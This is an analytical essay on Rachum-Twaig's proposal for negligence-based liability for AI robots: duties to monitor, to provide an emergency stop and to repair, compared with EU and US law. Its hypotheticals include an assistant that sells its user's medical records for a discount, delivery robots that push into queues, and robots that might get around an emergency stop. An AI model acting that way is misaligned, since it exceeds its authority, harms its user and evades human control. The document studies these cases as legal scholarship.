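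The reply works only if the firm would learn nothing useful from more research. That may be true of one particular act by one robot, but a firm can still learn by testing its robots, watching them in use and counting the accidents. Rachum-Twaig must accept this, because his own proposal includes a duty to monitor. Negligence also does not guarantee the right number of robots, because a firm that does not pay for the accidents it could not have prevented has a reason to build too many.

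No-fault insurance removes the need to prove fault or foreseeability. Several countries use it for road accidents, and in 2017 the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for some categories of robot, along with a compensation fund and a register linking each robot to its fund. Rachum-Twaig seems to have been open to the idea, since *Product Liability in the Age of Connected Devices and Artificial Intelligence*, an outline of the research project, listed insurance among the possible supplementary rules. In the finished article he accepts that insurance avoids the core difficulties but rejects it as a general solution.

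He mentions the usual worry that people take less care when insurance pays, but doubts it matters much for robots whose behaviour nobody can foresee. He gives more weight to the problem that a robot may have an American manufacturer, a British operator and a Japanese user. He thinks a scheme to replace tort law would need all three countries to join. He contrasts this with car insurance in New Zealand and Israel, which he says have no land borders, although Israel does. He also thinks it is unclear who should pay the premiums, and nearly impossible to set them when nobody can foresee the harm.

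These practical problems are serious but perhaps solvable. A country could require insurance for every robot used on its territory, wherever the manufacturer is. An insurer needs to know only roughly how much it will pay out in a year, not how each accident will happen. The first premiums would be guesses, but insurers could base later ones on actual claims. Rachum-Twaig himself accepts that no-fault insurance could work for self-driving cars, and for medical robots in countries with compulsory health insurance.

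### Should every victim be compensated?

These arguments reflect a disagreement about what liability is for. According to Rachum-Twaig, Vladeck argued in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) that the law should compensate any harm that AI causes, because otherwise users and consumers would bear their own losses.

Rachum-Twaig rejects this under both main theories of tort, each of which leaves some victims without compensation. Under the economic theory, the law should make someone pay only when that is efficient, for instance because it leads whoever can best prevent the harm to do so. Under the corrective-justice theory, which he and Somech had tried to reconcile with liability rules, people owe compensation only for harm they had a duty not to cause.

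This is right as an account of tort law. People already bear the losses from many accidents that were nobody's fault. But it does not settle the case of robots, because a company that releases a machine it knows it cannot predict may have wronged the people the machine hurts. It also does not rule out paying victims from a public fund, which would not have to follow the principles of tort law.

Few later scholars seem to have answered Rachum-Twaig's argument by name, but some dispute its premise. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) criticises the many scholars who treat AI as uniquely disruptive and infer from its opacity and unpredictability that existing liability rules are inadequate. Based on his own economic analysis, he thinks AI largely fits the traditional framework.

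*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, challenges him more pointedly. It argues that advanced AI is opaque and unpredictable because developers choose to put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making systems people can interpret and predict, not because it has to be. If that is correct, a developer who says that nobody could have foreseen the harm is partly responsible for making it unforeseeable. Rachum-Twaig could answer that machine learning unavoidably makes systems somewhat less predictable, as the drone example suggests. But he would still have to show that a particular system needed to be as unpredictable as it was.

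The two articles also differ on where victims will have most trouble in court. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* treats duty as the most urgent point for reform. It recommends clear rules in the victim's favour on duty, but would keep a detailed look at the facts for breach and causation. Rachum-Twaig thinks that duty is the easy part, and that a detailed look at the facts will fail for breach and causation.

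## His proposed rules and later work on AI

In his 2020 article, Rachum-Twaig proposes keeping negligence as the basic rule for AI-based robots and adding three duties to it. Other scholars had suggested treating robots as responsible agents, regulating how engineers program them, or creating a government agency to oversee AI development. Rachum-Twaig puts off the question of legal personhood for robots until "presumably a decade or more from now" and looks for a solution courts could use sooner.

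He reasons that even if nobody can foresee what a robot will do, somebody can usually notice when it starts behaving oddly, then stop it and fix it. He therefore proposes duties to monitor the robot, build in an emergency stop, and support and repair it after release. These duties apply to companies that offer a robot as a service as well as those that sell one, which closes a gap he had found in products liability.

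### Monitoring, stopping and repairing

He bases the monitoring duty on cybersecurity practice. Security teams cannot describe an attack that nobody has seen, so they use software that learns normal traffic patterns and flags departures from them. A similar system could watch a robot, or a second AI program could model one robot's tendencies and predict when it is about to cause harm. He doesn't want the monitor to block everything unexpected, because people buy these robots partly for their unexpected behaviour. In his interview with the Federmann Cyber Security Center, he said the aim was to "detect irregularities and react in a timely manner".

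Rachum-Twaig proposes a duty to warn potential victims after an alarm. He compares it to the duty manufacturers already have to warn buyers about dangers discovered after a sale.

The emergency stop would either shut the robot down or switch off its intelligence and leave a simpler machine. In the interview he gave this power to users. In the article, a manufacturer or operator that monitors the robot may also have to stop it remotely. He concedes that a stop won't always be possible and that some robots might get around it. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a surgical robot is halfway through an operation. He therefore accepts that nobody should be liable for leaving a robot running when stopping it would be unreasonable, and that a careless remote shutdown may itself be negligent.

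The repair duty resembles a product recall. If one car has faulty brakes, the manufacturer can check the rest of the batch, but robots that keep learning after they are sold become different from one another, so a fault in one may not exist in another. Designers would have to use the monitoring data to find out whether a problem is common or limited to one robot, and then recall and patch what they can. A designer that had enough information and did nothing could be liable for later harm. The repair duty therefore depends heavily on the monitoring duty, since a designer that collects no data has little idea what to repair.

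Each duty falls on whoever is better placed to carry it out. Designers would build in the stop button and supply the patches. Either the designer or the operator might do the monitoring, and anyone near the robot might have to press the button. Users can also be defendants, because a robot learns partly from them, and a user may unwittingly teach it something that later hurts a neighbour. After an alarm, only the party best placed to prevent the harm should be liable for it. That is sensible, but if the designer, operator and user each say that one of the others was best placed, the victim may face a long argument before anyone pays. Rachum-Twaig admits that so many parties complicate the analysis.

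### What follows from meeting or breaching a duty

If a company breaches one of the duties, the law presumes that it was negligent, and the victim does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen what the robot did. If the company meets the duties, products liability does not apply, and the victim has to prove negligence in the usual way. Rachum-Twaig calls this a quasi-safe harbour because the protection is only partial. He also expects that negligence will sometimes be easier to prove than it is today, because monitoring produces records.

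If his criticism of existing law is right and products liability claims over AI-based robots would mostly fail anyway, victims give up little. But if Herbosch is right that AI largely fits the existing rules, they lose a claim that works and keep a negligence claim they already had. The immunity is the part of the proposal that most favours the companies he advises.

Compliance also carries a risk for companies. Rachum-Twaig says that once a company monitors its robots, it may know enough about the risks to justify strict liability, or have enough control to be liable as an employer would be. A cautious company might therefore worry that the records it keeps to qualify for the safe harbour will later be grounds for denying it that protection.

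The rules apply only to harm that raises the problems of agency or foreseeability. This limit makes sense but is awkward to apply, because the court has to decide whether the harm was foreseeable before it knows which rules to use, although the new rules were supposed to spare it that question. A designer that has met all its duties will want the court to find that the harm was unforeseeable, because it gets the immunity only then, while the victim will argue that the harm was foreseeable.

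### Unclear points in the text

The article's conclusion is inconsistent with the rest of it on the burden of proof. In the introduction and the proposal itself, compliance puts the burden on the victim, but in the conclusion Rachum-Twaig writes that including an emergency stop "may shift the burden back to the designer". This is probably a slip, because a designer that had to disprove negligence with or without the stop would gain very little by including it.

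The scope of the presumption is less clear. Rachum-Twaig writes that breach will "trigger liability" and also that it forms a presumption of negligence, but defendants can usually rebut a presumption. He doesn't explain whether the breach must have caused the harm. Suppose a robot without a stop button swings its arm and breaks someone's wrist in half a second, too fast for anyone to have pressed a button. Holding the designer liable would make it pay for an omission that made no difference. But if the rule requires causation, victims will often have to prove what a stop button or a monitor would have changed, and causation was one of the elements he thought courts would struggle with.

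He also doesn't say who would set the standards. A monitor can be so sensitive that users ignore its alarms, or so insensitive that it misses most problems. If a legislature or regulator sets the required sensitivity beforehand, companies will know what they have to do. If a judge decides afterwards whether the monitoring was good enough, the case will be much like an ordinary negligence case. He leaves the full theoretical justification for the model to another work.

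A further difficulty is that he suggests treating a missing emergency stop as a design defect, after arguing that the law on design defects suits AI badly. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the usual problem is identifying a safer design and a foreseeable risk, and both are easy to identify here. The safer design is the same robot with a stop button, and anyone can foresee that a robot may need stopping. But products liability would not reach companies that only use robots to provide a service, whereas presumed negligence would, so it is unclear why he needs the design-defect rule.

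### The assistant that sells its user's data

The data-selling assistant from his interview is a good test of the rules. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to book a cheap holiday, and it sells her medical records to a data broker in return for a discount.

Suppose first that the designer had no monitoring system. It has breached a duty, so the court presumes negligence, and Dana doesn't have to prove that the designer could have foreseen the sale. But she could still get nothing, because her loss must also be one that the court will compensate. The three duties determine who was at fault, but they don't add to the kinds of harm for which courts award money. Rachum-Twaig counts privacy violations and purely financial losses among the harms that tort law covers poorly.

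Suppose that the designer met every duty. The monitor flagged an unusual transfer, the designer warned Dana at once, the stop worked, and a patch followed within days. Dana cannot use products liability and must prove negligence. If she can show from the records that forty other users had the same problem the month before and the designer delayed the patch, she has a good case. If she was the first, she will probably lose. If she ignored the warning and the assistant sold more of her data the next day, the court could reduce her compensation for the second sale because she was careless.

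In this example, the first sale takes less than a second and nobody can undo it, so the alarm protects the next user but not Dana. Monitoring and emergency stops work better against harm that builds up slowly or happens repeatedly.

Monitoring everything the assistant sends would also reveal all of Dana's secrets. Rachum-Twaig raises this privacy problem and answers that designers must build privacy into the monitoring, by making the data anonymous or by watching network traffic without exposing its readable content. That would work for many robots, but it is difficult for Dana's assistant, because the traffic alone might show that a file went to an unfamiliar address but not whether her records went to a new doctor or to a data broker. Software on her own device could check the content without passing it on, but the designer would then hold fewer records, and Dana would have less evidence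 for her negligence claim.

### Two alternatives with more strict liability

Anat Lior would make the human "principal" behind an AI system strictly liable, as an employer is for an employee. She describes the system as a judgment-proof agent, meaning one that can never pay damages itself. She argues that victims usually can't protect themselves from it, while the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. If a company has done everything right and its robot still hurts someone, Lior would hold the company liable, whereas under Rachum-Twaig's rules the victim would have to prove negligence and might well fail.

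The two positions are closer than this suggests. His main objection to the employer comparison was that nobody controls an unpredictable robot, but he accepts that a duty to monitor it might provide that control. If every operator had to watch its robots and be able to stop them, Lior's comparison would fit most of them fairly well.

Lior's approach has its own difficulty with cases like Dana's. An employer is liable to outsiders for what an employee does, but Dana is both the victim and, arguably, the person for whom the assistant was acting. Dana can recover only if the court treats the designer as the principal. Lior recognises that the principal may be hard to identify and that there may be several, and she would hold those in control liable.

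Guerra and Parisi, writing with Daniel Pi, propose a mixed approach in *Liability for robots I*. They study robots that a human operator partly controls, and in a companion paper they use an economic model to design a regime that combines negligence rules with strict liability for manufacturers, so that everyone involved has the right incentives. Rachum-Twaig's rules give a manufacturer that has met its duties little financial reason to make its robots safer than the set standard. Adding some strict liability could provide that reason, but it would also be open to his objection that manufacturers may be unable to learn about the risks.

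### European law in December 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules.

Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product whether or not it was careless. Software counts as a product. When judges decide whether something was defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its release. The victim normally has to prove the defect, but the court must presume one in any of these situations:

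- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to hand over.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

The presumption about safety rules works much like Rachum-Twaig's presumed negligence, since in both cases breaking a set standard helps the victim prove her claim. But a European manufacturer that follows every safety rule can still be liable if its product is defective, so it lacks the protection his proposal gives those who comply. There is no sign that his article influenced the drafters.

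The directive also has a rule similar to his repair duty. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the cause was a missing safety update within its control.

Foreseeability still matters in the European rules. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The maker of an AI-based robot would very likely raise this defence, but it would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is much harder than proving that it did not know about the defect itself.

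Dana would get little from the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. Selling her records neither destroys nor corrupts them. She would have to rely on EU data protection law, which the directive does not change.

Each country's own law still mostly governs claims based on fault, the kind that Rachum-Twaig's duties would strengthen. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, and describes renewed calls for a law.

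### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal statute, but members of Congress have proposed several. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. As of 4 December 2026 it was a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties against the companies that develop AI, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

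Liability for unintended actions directly addresses the problem Rachum-Twaig identified, because a developer could not defend itself simply by saying it never meant the model to act as it did. Much would depend on the final wording. "Third parties" would naturally include a stranger whom someone else's assistant defrauds, but perhaps not Dana, who was using the assistant herself.

The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. Surprisingly, Rachum-Twaig's duties don't include testing before release. A company could release a robot it had barely tested and still qualify for the safe harbour if it monitored the robot, could stop it and patched it afterwards. A victim could argue that the lack of testing was negligent, but she would have to prove it.

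### Should robots follow social norms?

Rachum-Twaig said in the Federmann interview that he planned to work on a "more robust, contextualized approach" to regulating robots. In 2020 and 2021, he worked with Somech and the German legal scholar Eric Hilgendorf on the Volkswagen Foundation project. In his next work with Somech, he turned from compensation for harm to how robots should behave.

In a 2022 chapter in *Robots in a Civilized Society*, Rachum-Twaig and Somech ask whether the law should require robots to follow social norms when they deal with people. They consider how large numbers of social robots might change existing norms, then classify interactions between people and robots by the norms involved. Finally, they offer a legal framework for deciding when, and how far, robots should have to comply.

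Suppose, for example, that delivery robots push to the front of every queue to finish their rounds as fast as possible. Nobody is hurt, and each person waits only a minute longer, so tort law provides no remedy. But if it happens every day, people may stop queueing too. The three duties from 2020 would help little, because they are meant to prevent and compensate harm to particular victims, and a monitor designed to detect unusual behaviour would soon classify the pushing as normal.

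A legal requirement to follow norms is useful only if designers can meet it. In a footnote to the 2020 article, Rachum-Twaig doubted that they could. The American scholar Bryan Casey had imagined programming morality into robots, but Rachum-Twaig thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that such programming would restrain a robot that acts independently. Norms may be easier in one respect, since a robot could learn them by watching people instead of following a written list, though it would also learn people's bad habits.

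### AI law in Israel

He returned to AI as a practising lawyer in July 2024 with a short commentary, *Legal Implications of AI in Israel*. Dat and Rachum-Twaig (2024) report that Israel had no legal definition of AI and, according to the Ministry of Justice and the Israel Innovation Authority, no plans for a general AI law. Courts would apply existing laws to AI, and regulators might add rules for particular sectors. The two lawyers expected this approach to continue, with changes that would probably mirror those in the United States and the EU.

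They point out that the Protection of Privacy Law applies when developers use personal data to train or run an AI system. The law has changed since their commentary, with its thirteenth amendment.

Much of the commentary describes what lawyers now do for clients. They analyse the risks of AI systems, write internal policies on AI use, examine AI risks before a merger or investment, and draft contracts that divide liability along the supply chain. These contracts can settle which company ultimately pays, but they do not bind passers-by injured by a robot. Who must compensate them depends on tort law, which is not among the existing laws the commentary lists. It also does not mention monitoring duties or emergency stops. These omissions may mean little in a brief overview for clients, but the commentary does not present his 2020 proposals as something Israeli companies should already be following.
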